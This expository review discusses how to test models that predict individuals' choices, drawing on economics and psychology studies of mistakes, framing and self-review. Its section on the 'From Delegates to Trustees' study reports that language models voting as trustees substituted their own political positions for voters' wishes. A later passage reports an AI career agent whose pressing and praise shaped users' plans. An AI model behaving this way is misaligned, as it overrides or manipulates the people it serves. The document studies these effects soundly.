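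When a person's stated ideal reflects how they like to see themselves, their real choices might be better evidence of what they want. If a tester used the stated ideal as the right answer, a model would gain points for matching that self-image. Actions that require giving something up for the ideal, such as blocking an app, paying for a class or asking a friend to hold them to a promise, are better evidence than an answer in an interview, although people can do these things for show as well.

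### Letting a model decide what is good for people

A developer might respond by having the model work out what would be best for the person. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach to voting with language models. The paper borrows its terms from political theory, where a delegate votes as the people they represent would, while a trustee uses their own judgement about what is good for those people.

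The researchers had the language model GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters. Four models then voted on behalf of each one. As delegates, they predicted how the voter would vote. As trustees, they estimated how well off the voter would be if they voted yes and if they voted no. In one version they gave each option a score from 0 to 100 for each of the next six five-year periods, and the researchers added the scores up with a weight α between 0 and 1:

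total = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

The vote went to the option with the higher total. Suppose a policy would give a voter scores of 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 over six periods, and rejecting it would give 60 in each. If α is 1, every period counts equally, and the vote is yes, by 390 to 360. If α is 0.5, each period counts half as much as the one before, and the vote is no, by about 118 to 97.

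On subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, the models generally moved closer to the experts when they gave most weight to the long term. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from about 75% when the models acted as delegates to nearly 100% when they acted as trustees. The exception was the smaller GPT-4o mini, which on average moved away from the experts, mainly because its answers on genetically modified food and tariffs changed with the wording.

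On contested policies, the models moved towards their own positions when they voted as long-term trustees instead of delegates. These positions, which the models gave when asked without mention of any voter, tended to be liberal. GPT-4o's votes matched its own position 63% of the time as a delegate and 83% as a long-term trustee. Average support for more immigration across the four models rose from 59% to 92%.

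The improvement on expert-backed policies is hard to interpret because the models' own positions already matched the experts' on every one of them. The models may have weighed the evidence about each voter's interests, or they may have shifted towards their own positions.

The change was also much larger for some voters than for others. The table shows how often votes on contested policies agreed with the model's own position.

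| Imaginary voters | As delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

As delegates, the models put Republicans and Democrats 73 points apart, but as trustees only 24. The smaller gap need not all be bias. People who vote differently may have similar interests, and a voter on a low income might gain from a policy they oppose. But on subjects where experts disagree, a model has weak grounds for deciding that so many Republicans are voting against their own interests. Considered judgement can also differ from long-term welfare, since someone may think carefully and still vote for a policy that will cost them money because they think it is fair.

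The voters were imaginary and could not be asked whether they agreed with their trustees, so Fulay and colleagues say that the work needs repeating with real people. A test on real past votes would penalise a trustee for every departure from the person's vote, whether it had found a mistake or substituted its own politics. One warning sign of substitution would be that the trustee's departures favour the same positions for very different people, and that it also takes those positions when it hasn't been told whom it represents.

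## Choosing which past decisions to count

To avoid relying on anyone else's idea of what is good for a person, a tester can score models on that person's real choices but leave out the ones least likely to express their judgement. For the woman who watches another episode after 11 p.m., the tester could score models only on what she does earlier in the evening. The tester needs a reason for leaving out a choice besides disapproving of it, and that reason is hard to find.

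### Choices that rest on a misunderstanding

Economists face the same difficulty when they use people's choices to judge whether a policy benefits them. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, start from a rule that never overrules the person. Roughly, one option ranks above another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available. If the man with the delivery app picks fruit in the afternoon and crisps at night for the same delivery time, the rule ranks neither above the other. Bernheim and Rangel don't claim that a true preference lies behind the choices, so they avoid the objection to imagining a perfectly rational agent inside each person. But the rule gives few answers about anyone whose choices vary at random, because a single stray order of crisps among a thousand orders of fruit prevents it from ranking fruit above crisps.

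Dropping some of a person's choices yields more answers about their welfare. One criterion is to discard a choice if independent evidence shows that the person misperceived the options, and to use the remaining choices as the guide to welfare. A person can misperceive the options by overlooking one, forgetting a relevant fact, misjudging the consequences, or learning less from experience than they could have.

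Suppose someone picks one option when a researcher describes both aloud, and the other when part of the description is in writing. The two choices alone don't show which one to count. If we then learn that the room was dark, or that an eye doctor had certified the person blind, we would count the choice made after the spoken description. Neither fact has anything to do with which option is better, so the tester can use it without judging what the person ought to want.

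Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice that a person makes in suspect conditions and contradicts by their choices in other conditions. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know traffic comes from the right. To find out what these visitors want, one should look at the crossings where they are clearly watching the traffic.

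A short test of what the person knew can provide evidence of misunderstanding, and so can changing the information they receive. Ludwig and colleagues describe a study of New York court summonses for minor offences, in which 47% of recipients failed to appear. A redesigned form that put the time and place near the top reduced that share by seven percentage points. A model of the original recipients could have predicted many absences correctly, and a tester might have concluded that these people had decided to stay away, when at least some of them had not understood the form. The experiment doesn't show which ones, and most of the absences remained with the clearer form.

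The criterion is much less useful for akrasia. The dinner guest who takes two portions of ice cream understands the options, so the choice still counts. Bernheim and Rangel do discount some choices by people with addictions. They argue that repeated drug use damages the brain's system for forecasting rewards, so that it malfunctions around cues the person associates with the drug. They would therefore rely on choices made away from those cues, including commitments made beforehand. This use of the criterion is much more ambitious than its use in the dark room example, because it depends on a theory of how the brain produces the choice.

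Bernheim and Rangel give two reasons not to skip the evidence and treat whatever the person usually chooses as their judgement. First, there is no neutral way to count choices, since a person may face bad conditions every day and good ones once a year. Second, the rare choice may be the one to trust, for instance if it was the only time anybody explained the options properly.

### Choices that agree across frames

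A tester with no evidence about what people understood may still know how the options were presented to them. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, use differences in presentation to work out what some people prefer, even if each person chooses only once.

Suppose a firm divides its new employees into two groups at random. It enrols the first group in a savings plan unless they opt out, and 90% stay in. The second group has to sign up, and 50% do. Suppose also that the default only ever pulls people towards it. Anyone who signs up would then also have stayed in if enrolled automatically, so 50% of employees want the plan under both frames. Anyone who opts out would not have signed up either, so 10% refuse it under both. The other 40% go along with whichever default they get. Among the employees who choose consistently, the share who want the plan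 is:

50 / (50 + 10) = 83%

This calculation assumes that people prefer whatever they would choose under both defaults, that the default doesn't change how good the plan is for them, and that the groups are alike. The assumption that the default only ever sways people towards itself matters less than one might expect. If some contrary employees join only when they have to sign up, the true share of consistent employees who want the plan is still at least 83%. At the extreme, 10% of employees are contrary, 40% want the plan under both defaults, and nobody refuses it under both, so the share is 100%.

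The tester also has to decide what counts as a frame. Goldin and Reck point out that someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer isn't being inconsistent, because the season affects how much they enjoy each one. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else made the choice. A red car is still red if an assistant buys it, but the hour at which the owner would have chosen it no longer applies, because that is a fact about the owner's choosing.

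The data don't directly show what the 40% who follow the default want. If none of them want the plan, 50% of all employees want it, and if all of them do, 90% want it. Applying the 83% to everyone requires assuming that whether people follow the default is unrelated to whether they want the plan. This assumption fails if, for example, people overrule a default only when they have a lot to gain, and those who want the plan have more to gain than those who don't.

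In their 2018 working paper, Goldin and Reck applied the method to an American health care and insurance firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in April 1998. Before the change, 49.1% joined the plan, and afterwards 85.9% did. By the same calculation, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those wanted the plan. The estimate of how many employees overall wanted it depends on assumptions about the rest.

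| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of all employees who want the plan |
|---|---|
| None | 49% to 86% |
| They want it as often as consistent employees do | 78% |
| They want it no more often than consistent employees do | 49% to 78% |
| They want it as often as consistent employees of the same age, pay, sex and race | 75% |
| They follow the default because they have little at stake | 69% |

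The 78% is probably too high, because the groups of employees who chose more consistently also wanted the plan more. Allowing for age, race and sex, employees earning over $50,000 were 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent employees, the higher earners were also 41 points more likely to want the plan. A tester who scored a model only on consistent choices would test it disproportionately on well-paid people.

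Goldin and Reck's method estimates shares of a group, whereas someone testing a digital twin needs to know which individual choices to count. If a default can only make people more likely to choose the default option, the tester can count any choice that goes against it. With 100 employees in each group of the invented firm, the tester would count the choices of the 50 who signed up and the 10 who opted out. The other 140 choices are ambiguous, although 60 of them came from people who would have made the same choice under the other default.

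With this selection, a model that knows each person's default could get all 60 right by always predicting the opposite, without knowing anything else about them. The tester would have to hide the default from the model and compare its score with the 83% it would get by always predicting that the employee joins.

People can make the same choice under either default and still be mistaken. An employee counts as consistent even if they refuse the plan both times because they give too little thought to old age. Goldin and Reck state that their method recovers preferences only if the frame is the sole reason people choose badly. They have some evidence that the refusals at this firm weren't just short-sighted. Employees could keep the firm's contributions only if they stayed for two years, and the groups that wanted the plan least were also the most likely to leave before then. People who expect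 to leave soon have a good reason to refuse, although people who change jobs often may also be more impatient.

### Choices that survive new information

One way to learn what people who follow a default want is to make it easier for them to choose well. Goldin and Reck give an invented example of a company that wants to use its customers' data. When customers have to opt in, 40% allow it, and when they have to opt out, 65% do. These figures imply that 75% choose consistently. Suppose the figures become 45% and 50% when something, such as less time pressure, makes customers less susceptible to the default. Now 95% choose consistently. The share who consistently allow the use of their data has risen by five points, so a quarter of the 20% of customers who became consistent want to allow it. The method works only if the new conditions affect how people choose and not what they want.

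Ludwig and colleagues propose a broader check on whether a choice expresses considered judgement. They would take a small random sample of people who decide with an algorithm's help, and give them more information, other suggestions and different ways of looking at the choice. If someone's decision stays the same, one might in some circumstances treat it as what they would decide on reflection. Ludwig and colleagues call the method imperfect.

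In an older experiment they describe, researchers asked students to imagine running an airline company that had nearly finished a $10 million project to build a plane that radar can't detect. A competitor had then produced a better and cheaper one. About 85% of the students said they would spend the last $1 million. When researchers described the same decision without mentioning the money already spent, most students said no. A student who would answer the two versions differently fails the check. In this case there is good reason to prefer the second answer, because the money already spent is gone either way. Most reframings give no such reason to prefer one answer, so a switch shows only that at least one of them was unreliable.

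Nobody can rerun a person's past with different information, but a record sometimes shows them facing the same choice under different conditions. If someone has renewed their insurance through a website, through a broker and over the phone, and chose the same cover each time, the choice probably didn't depend on how the options appeared. Large decisions seldom allow this comparison, because few people choose a career or decide whether to have a child several times in different circumstances.

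A person may stand by a decision out of stubbornness or because they thought it through. Someone with a firm but false belief may dismiss every new fact, while a more open-minded person may change a sound decision because of a clever argument. The tester also has to stick to information that was available when the person made the decision.

Ludwig and colleagues also suggest using what psychologists know about particular biases to pick out trustworthy decisions. For example, a doctor who has seen a dozen patients in a row with a disease may feel that a healthy one is due, an error known as the gambler's fallacy. A diagnosis made after a mixture of cases is probably closer to the doctor's considered judgement. A tester could select past diagnoses this way without knowing which ones were right. But the tester has to decide how long a run is too long, because psychologists haven't measured precisely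 how the bias grows with each case. The selected diagnoses could also still contain any other kind of error.

### From clicks to comments

People respond to the same thing in several ways, some more deliberate than others. Kleinberg et al. suggest ranking these responses by how automatic they are. On social media, clicking on an article is usually more automatic than reading it to the end or commenting on it. Predictions of behaviour are least likely to match what a person wants when their automatic and deliberate responses conflict.

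Suppose someone opens 60 of every 100 celebrity stories they see and finishes five, and opens 20 of every 100 science articles and finishes 15. A model that predicts they will choose celebrity stories would score well on clicks, but a model that predicts science would score better on articles finished. The tester could count only finished articles, or could combine the two measures, since clicks are plentiful but biased and finished articles are rarer and noisier.

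Kleinberg et al. warn that a response "less prone to bias" is still not an unbiased one. Suppose users are 12 percentage points less likely to click on a post by a friend of another ethnicity, and six points less likely to comment on it. If they thought about it properly, the gap might vanish, or it might level off at five points. We can't tell which from the data, because they contain no responses more deliberate than a comment. Estimating the gap beyond that point requires a mathematical model of how automatic behaviour works, and Kleinberg et al. say that psychology mostly lacks models precise enough for this.

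The ranking is also open to doubt. A comment takes more effort than a click, but an angry person can write one without much reflection. Kleinberg et al. also accept that an automatic response can be better than a deliberate one in predictable situations where people have had plenty of practice. For example, an experienced cook who adds salt without thinking probably doesn't need correcting.

Even so, allowing for one well-understood bias can be worthwhile. People click more on search results near the top of the page, partly because they look there first and stop early. Researchers measured this by tracking eye movements, and search engineers used the findings to improve rankings, even though nobody had a complete account of what searchers wanted. A tester with shopping records could similarly allow for the order in which a website displayed its products.

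### Commitments made in advance

People sometimes make one choice to control a later one. In Save More Tomorrow, an American retirement programme that Ludwig and colleagues discuss, employees could talk to a financial consultant and then commit part of their future pay rises to saving. Of the 315 employees approached, 286 wanted the advice. Committing part of a future rise avoids the immediate loss of spending money that makes saving hard, so that commitment may be better evidence of what an employee wants than their previous saving rate.

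The consultant also influenced the contribution rate that employees committed to. His software usually recommended the maximum the plan allowed, but he found that the average worker who saw this figure did nothing. So, probably sensibly, he limited the recommended increase to 5% unless an employee said they were willing to go higher.

The phone limits in Allcott and colleagues' field experiment are closer to what a tester needs, because people set them for themselves and could compare them with their actual use each day. Suppose someone limits Instagram to 30 minutes a day, then asks for extra time and spends 50 minutes on the app. The tester can score a model against either the limit, which is evidence about the person's judgement, or the 50 minutes, which are their behaviour, since both are real choices.

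The example of the woman with the television series shows how much this can matter. Model A predicts her considered judgement every time, and Model B also predicts the 15 late-night lapses. Suppose she set her television each afternoon to switch off at 11 p.m., and on those 15 nights she turned it back on.

| What the tester counts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 choices | 80% | 95% |
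| All 100, with each late choice worth a fifth of an early one | 91% | 94% |
| Only the 85 choices before 11 p.m. | 94% | 94% |
| The 85 early choices, and the timer in place of the 15 late ones | 95% | 80% |

Giving the late choices less weight shrinks Model B's lead but can't remove it, because any weight above zero rewards a model for predicting lapses. Leaving those choices out produces a tie. Only the timer provides evidence about what she wanted on those nights, and using it reverses the ranking.

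This works only if the decision to set the timer should count for more than the decision to turn the television back on. Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices alone can't establish this. Some people trust the earlier decision because it was made away from temptation. Others say that people can properly appreciate a pleasure only when it is close, and that they think about it too intellectually from a distance. Asking the person in advance which decision should count doesn't settle the matter, because their answer would also be a decision made from a distance.

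As with the phone limits, experience can make a commitment more credible. A timer the woman set once and then gave up would be much weaker evidence than one she kept setting for months. Having made no commitment is weaker evidence still, because many people who would like one never think of it or can't find a way to make it.

### How selection changes the score

Every one of these methods leaves fewer decisions to test the model on. If a model gets 80% right on 1,000 independent choices, its true accuracy is probably within about 2.5 percentage points of that figure. If only 50 of the choices pass the tester's filter, the margin grows to about 11 points, and two rather different models may be impossible to tell apart.

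The choices that remain may also be the easy ones, since people tend to choose consistently when one option is plainly better. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, a filter that kept only the easy problems would have raised the best agent's score from 74% to 99% without improving the agent. The tester should recalculate the baselines for the choices that remain, because a model given no information about the person may predict them just as well.

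Whoever chooses the filter can influence the result. A tester who distrusts late nights can make Model B look no better than Model A, and one who trusts the timer can make Model B look much worse. It helps to fix the rules before seeing any scores. When the evidence is thin, Bernheim and Rangel recommend treating a situation as provisionally suspect and checking whether restoring its choices changes the conclusions. People who disagree about the rules can still agree on which model is better if the same one wins under every reasonable rule.

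They add that a serious disagreement about a particular situation could in principle come down to whether the person had processed the information properly, which is a narrow question of fact. Answering that question may well settle an argument about a form that somebody misread, but it is less likely to settle one about the television. The woman may have understood her options equally well when she set the timer and when she turned the television back on.

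## Asking people to review their own past decisions

When a record doesn't show which of a person's choices to trust, a tester can ask the person. The tester shows them a sample of their held-out choices, with the facts they had at the time, and asks what they would now endorse. The tester can then score a model against both what the person did and what they say they would have done on reflection.

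### Scoring a model against both records

Suppose the woman who watches too much television reviews all 100 of her evenings and reports her considered judgement correctly. She stands by 80 of the decisions, and both models predicted all 80. The other 20 are discordant cases, in which her choice and her judgement differ. Only these cases distinguish between the models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
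| 80 decisions she stands by | 80 | 80 |
| 20 discordant cases, scored against her choices | 0 | 15 |
| 20 discordant cases, scored against her judgement | 20 | 5 |

For a yes-or-no decision, a prediction about a discordant case matches exactly one of the two records, so each model's two scores on these cases add up to 20.

The score on discordant cases can mislead on its own. A model that always predicted an early night would match her judgement on all 15 late-night lapses, however badly it misjudged the evenings when she was right to keep watching. The tester should also report the model's score on the other 80 decisions.

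### How many decisions to review

A hundred reviews is a lot to ask of anyone, but comparing two models takes far fewer. Models A and B make different predictions only on the 15 late nights. On the other evenings, they are both right or both wrong, so reviewing those evenings can't change which model is ahead. If the woman endorses going to bed on all 15 late nights, Model A leads by 15 percentage points in judgement accuracy. If she endorses going to bed on nine and watching another episode on six, Model A leads by three points.

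Those leads are exact for the 100 recorded decisions, but less certain for future evenings. If two models were equally good, 15 disagreements would split 11 to 4 or more unevenly about 12% of the time, and 12 to 3 or more unevenly about 4% of the time.

Reviewing only the disagreements doesn't show how often she lapses, because she would disown all 15 of those choices even though her lapse rate is 20%. The tester needs a random sample to estimate the rate. If she reviews 25 random evenings and disowns five of the choices, the estimate is 20%, plus or minus roughly 16 points (about 14 after adjusting for the sample being a quarter of the whole record). With a much longer record, narrowing the margin to five points would take about 250 reviews.

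With a margin of 16 points, the limits on judgement accuracy are too wide to be of much use. If the lapse rate could be anywhere from 4% to 36%, a model with a choice accuracy of 95% could have a judgement accuracy from 59% to 100%. Scoring the model directly against the 25 reviewed answers is better, and would give Model B about 85%, plus or minus 14 points.

The tester can also combine the two approaches by having her review the 15 disagreements and a random 25 of the remaining 85 evenings. These 40 reviews would estimate the lapse rate to within about eight points, compared with about 12 if all 40 evenings were picked at random. The eight is a rough figure because the 25 random evenings would probably include only one or two lapses.

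### Choices that break a rule the person accepts

A review is useful only if people will disown some of their choices but not do so indiscriminately. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested this with real money in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, some rules for choosing between lotteries. One rule was that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A when only A and B are on offer. Participants could let a rule make a later choice for them or make it themselves.

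Participants accepted the six standard rules about 85% of the time. To catch people who would agree to anything, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as choosing A from A, B and C but choosing B once C is removed. Participants accepted these about 10% of the time.

Participants then worked through 33 lottery problems designed to provoke violations of the rules. People who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who had not. Afterwards, each participant saw every case in which their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, with the rule and the choices side by side. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing, and the revised decisions could determine their pay.

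| Rule the person had accepted | Violations | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Ignore a third option you wouldn't pick | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer A to C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore what two mixed lotteries have in common | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Keep your preference when both lotteries are mixed with a third | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
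| Take the lottery with better chances of a large prize, whatever counts as large | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the few remaining cases, people changed their choices and either still broke the rule or dropped it too. People were not just obeying whatever rule was on the screen, because when they had accepted an opposite rule and broken it, they changed their choices to fit it only 20% of the time and dropped it 35% of the time.

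The researchers picked problems that people tend to get wrong, so the 47% is not a lapse rate. Leaving a choice unchanged is also not good evidence that someone endorses it. People left about half of their violations of the last rule in the table unchanged, even though that rule was the most popular of the six and breaking it means taking a plainly worse lottery. Some of them probably didn't understand the explanation.

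Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the same data. They objected that the original analysis counted every violation separately, which gave extra weight to people who made many. After correcting for this, they compared each rule with its opposite. People were clearly more willing to change their choices to fit the standard rule for only two rules, the one about a third option and the one about A, B and C. Very few people had accepted the opposite of the rule about choosing the same way each time, so the data provide little evidence about that rule.

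They then repeated the experiment online with 451 people, using only the rule about a third option. On average, participants corrected 21% of their violations of the rule and 7% of their violations of its opposite. By the same measure, the figures in the original laboratory data were 71% and 17%. The effect was still present online but much smaller. About half of the online participants accepted the opposite rule, so many of them may not have understood what they were agreeing to.

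The rule about mixing in a third lottery matters for Ellis and Huang's test of AI agents, because people break this rule when they switch lotteries after both chances of winning shrink to a quarter. In an online follow-up with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of violations, and changed them to fit the opposite rule just as often. Bayle and colleagues also cite two large studies by Humphrey and Kruse, in which people kept breaking the rule after reading arguments for it. People may reject the rule or find it too complicated to apply. Either way, a tester has weak grounds for calling these choices lapses, and an agent that reproduces them may be matching what people would endorse.

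### Reconsidered retirement investments

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, showed people pairs of their own choices, rather than first asking them to accept a general principle as the experiments on rules did. They asked 596 students at Cornell University to make hypothetical investments that would determine how much they could spend each year after age 65. The same investment appeared in several forms. For example, one screen showed a gamble in two stages, and another showed the overall chance of each result.

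When a student had chosen differently on two such screens, the researchers showed them both and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way in both or differently. Students could then change one choice, both or neither. About half of the pairs students reviewed were already consistent and served as a placebo.

Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students returned and repeated the procedure. Across the two sessions, they revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs and only 1.9% of the consistent ones. Inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of possible cases at first to 8.4% by the end of the second review. Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell from 38.1% of possible cases to 5.3%.

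Students did not correct one kind of inconsistency. Some chose differently depending on whether the screen also showed what could have happened earlier but didn't. This information is irrelevant in economic theory, but repeated review didn't reduce its effect. If someone keeps taking such information into account after seeing both versions of the choice, that is some evidence that it belongs in their considered judgement.

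Benjamin and colleagues also fitted a standard model of risk-taking to the choices. By the end of the second session, the variance of the errors, which measures how widely choices scattered around the model's predictions, had fallen by 70%. They found no systematic change in people's average caution, although that estimate was imprecise. So the review may have removed mostly random error. If so, a model that learned a typical student's caution from the original choices would also predict the revised ones reasonably well. The experiment offers little evidence that review removes systematic errors.

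Both teams' experiments support the first step of the method, since people reject some of their past choices and mostly keep the consistent ones. Neither team used the revised choices to score a model of an individual.

### Quick and slow answers from the same people

Reviews take time, so it would help if a model could learn from a few reviews and many ordinary choices. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried a version of this with quick and slow answers to factual questions.

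Participants did two tasks. In the first, they judged, without looking anything up, whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They had 15 seconds to give a first answer, another 60 seconds to change it, and then another 180. In the second, they judged whether a politician's statement was true and could search the web, with time limits of 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Every answer was a probability, so someone fairly sure that a statement was true might enter 80%.

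The researchers collected 18,577 answers to the estimation questions from 619 people, and 7,974 answers about political statements from 594 people. They trained several algorithms to predict the slow answers in a test set. In one version, the algorithms could learn from all the slow answers outside the test set. In another, the researchers removed the slow answers for 97% of person-question pairs, leaving only the quick answer for most of them.

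The table shows the average squared error, so lower is better. An error of 0.138 corresponds to missing the person's answer by about 37 percentage points, and 0.098 to missing it by about 31.

| Method | Estimation, all slow answers | Estimation, few slow answers | Politics, all slow answers | Politics, few slow answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
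| Trend in everyone's answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Matrix factorisation, as in film recommendations | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Answers of the most similar people | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| The correct answer, with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| People's average answer, given the correct one | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

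Removing nearly all the slow answers made the predictions only somewhat worse, which is encouraging for anyone who can collect only a few reviews. But the best method overall ignored who the person was and pooled everyone's answers to the same question, so its success is not evidence that an algorithm had learned how a particular person thinks things through. Predicting the correct answer with full confidence did much worse than always predicting 50%, because people given a few minutes often remain unsure or get the answer wrong.

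Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was poorly suited to such tests, for three reasons. The slow answers were more accurate than the quick ones, but by less than they had hoped. Half of the participants answered five questions or fewer, so the researchers couldn't separate real differences between people from noise. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for an algorithm to learn from the wording which ones people would find hard. They recommended collecting far more answers from each person and choosing tasks where extra thought keeps improving the answers. They also suggested asking for views, such as how useful a research paper is to the reader, as well as facts. They had tried that task, but volunteers gave too few answers.

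The app that collected the answers has been discontinued, according to *Predicting Slow Judgments*, the project page of Ought, the research organisation that ran the study with the University of Oxford. In 2018, the language models the team tried fitted the small dataset too closely to be useful on new questions. Current models have removed one of the obstacles, because they can read a question and often work out the answer. But the last row of the table suggests that having the correct answer would not have been enough. On the estimation questions, a method given the correct answer did worse than the trend in everyone's answers when the algorithms had all the slow answers, and only slightly better when they had few. A language model would also need data on how each person's view changes with thought.

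The more recent *From Weights to Words* describes experiments in which 450 people responded to moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films. In some versions, participants rated two models' predictions about them on held-out pairs that the researchers had selected because the models disagreed. This is close to having the woman review only the 15 late nights. But a prediction can sway the person rating it, so it would be safer to ask her what she endorses before she sees either prediction.

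### Hindsight and poor memory

In the revision experiments, participants reviewed choices they had made in the same session, with all the facts still in front of them and without knowing how any of the gambles would turn out. Real past decisions are harder to review because people may no longer have all the facts and may already know the outcome.

Someone who bought a flat before prices fell will find it hard to say what they would have decided without knowing about the fall. The tester should show them the listing, the survey and the mortgage offer as they were on the day and, where possible, pick decisions whose outcome the person never learned. To check for hindsight, the tester can compare decisions that looked equally sensible at the time but turned out differently. If someone rejects 30% of those that went badly and 5% of those that went well, the outcomes are probably influencing the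 answers.

Documents help with memory too, but they rarely include everything that mattered, such as how ill or worried the person was. The review should therefore allow "I can't tell" as an answer. Suppose the woman can't remember five of the 15 late nights and endorses going to bed on the other ten. Model A's lead is then between five and 15 points, which is still enough to rank the models.

People can also confidently misremember, which tends to inflate the lapse rate. Suppose the woman gives the wrong answer about one decision in ten, whether or not it was a lapse. She would disown 18 of her 20 lapses but also eight of her 80 sound choices, so the tester would estimate a lapse rate of 26% instead of 20%. The 1.9% revision rate for consistent pairs suggests that people rarely disown sound choices when the choices are fresh. They probably do so more often after a year. Asking about the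 same decisions again some weeks later would show how stable the answers are.

### The wish to look consistent and pressure from the interviewer

People may defend a past choice because it was theirs. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that after choosing, people often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if their initial preference was weak. *Capturing Human Cognitive Styles with Language* (2025) repeated a 2004 experiment in which people chose between two job offers that each required compromises. The original experiment found that people's preferences tended to shift towards the job they chose.

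A review affected in this way would find too few lapses, which would favour Model B. The tester could describe the evening without reminding the woman what she did, and ask her to decide again. But the revision experiments worked by showing people their own choices, and some mistakes may be hard to notice otherwise. One solution is to show the original choice for a random half of the decisions. If she endorses what she did much more often in that half, the difference measures how strongly the reminder affects her.

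The interviewer can push the other way. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that showing people an inconsistency inevitably hints that they should fix it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) similarly says that experiments that teach people a rule or argue for it involve a kind of "education" or "preaching". The consistent pairs in the Cornell study don't rule this out, because they gave students nothing to fix. Offering people the opposite of each rule is a better check.

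Even with that check, some of the people who changed their choices to fit the rule about mixing lotteries may have deferred to it without thinking it through. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study, people with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit the rule in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. People with above-average scores did each about equally often, at 27% and 30%.

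An AI interviewer can also put pressure on people. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI agent that helped people reflect on their careers. How often the agent pressed participants for a decision was associated with how securely they held their plans afterwards. Its praise seemed to reassure people about the path they were already on.

The wording of the question matters for the same reason. "Do you regret staying up?" invites the woman to say yes. It would be fairer to ask what she would choose given what she knew at 11 p.m., and to mix in evenings when she did go to bed. The interviewer shouldn't know what either model predicted.

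Reviews also need to be short. In one version of the laboratory experiment, participants had to pay a dollar to choose for themselves instead of following a rule. They left 33% of violations unresolved at the first opportunity to revise and 65% at the last. A tired reviewer may leave a lapse uncorrected because correcting it takes effort.

### Which later self to ask

Even an honest reviewer with a perfect memory may no longer want what they wanted when they made the decision. Suppose a man of 45 reviews his decision at 25 to take a well-paid job abroad, and says he should have stayed near his parents. He may be correcting a mistake, or applying values he has acquired since. If the tester asks him to judge by the values he had at 25, he has to predict what his younger self would have concluded. That is the model's task, and he could get it wrong too.

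It helps to ask soon after the decision. The morning after a late night, the woman remembers the evening, the temptation has passed, and her values are unlikely to have changed. But she is tired and has already had the pleasure of the extra episode, so she may be too hard on herself. Waiting for a free afternoon would avoid this, but she would remember less of the evening. An answer doesn't deserve more trust just because it took longer, since people make some choices less well when they analyse their reasons.

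Asking can also change what she does next. Kanwal and Tran argue that measuring a preference is an intervention, because people partly work out what they want in response to the question. After reviewing 15 late nights, she might start going to bed earlier. The tester should therefore finish collecting her choices before the reviews begin, or the later choices won't be a fair test of a model that learned from the earlier ones.

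Asking on two occasions shows whether the timing matters. Suppose she endorses going to bed on all 15 nights when the tester asks the next morning, but on only nine when the tester asks on a Sunday afternoon. Model A leads by 15 points on her morning answers and by three on her Sunday answers, so it is the better model either way. If she endorsed going to bed on only six nights when asked on Sunday, Model B would lead by three points on those answers. The tester would then have to report both results, because more reviews wouldn't settle which set of answers should count.

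## The case of patients who can no longer decide

An unconscious patient can't review past decisions, but somebody still has to decide about their treatment. In the United States, at least 70% of deaths in intensive care result from a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves, according to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*. Doctors therefore already rely on predictions, usually from a close relative, of what the patient would want. Some researchers think software could help make these predictions.

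### The substituted judgement standard

Some patients have left an advance directive, a written statement of the treatment they would want, and doctors are generally supposed to follow it. Most people never write one, and directives often don't cover what later happens. The decision then usually passes to a surrogate, typically the next of kin. Under the substituted judgement standard, the surrogate should make the decision the patient would have made. If too little is known about the patient's wishes, the surrogate should choose what is best for the patient.

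*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgement into a question (what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances if they had capacity) and a moral claim (that this is the right decision to make for them). Testing a model on held-out choices can help answer only the question.

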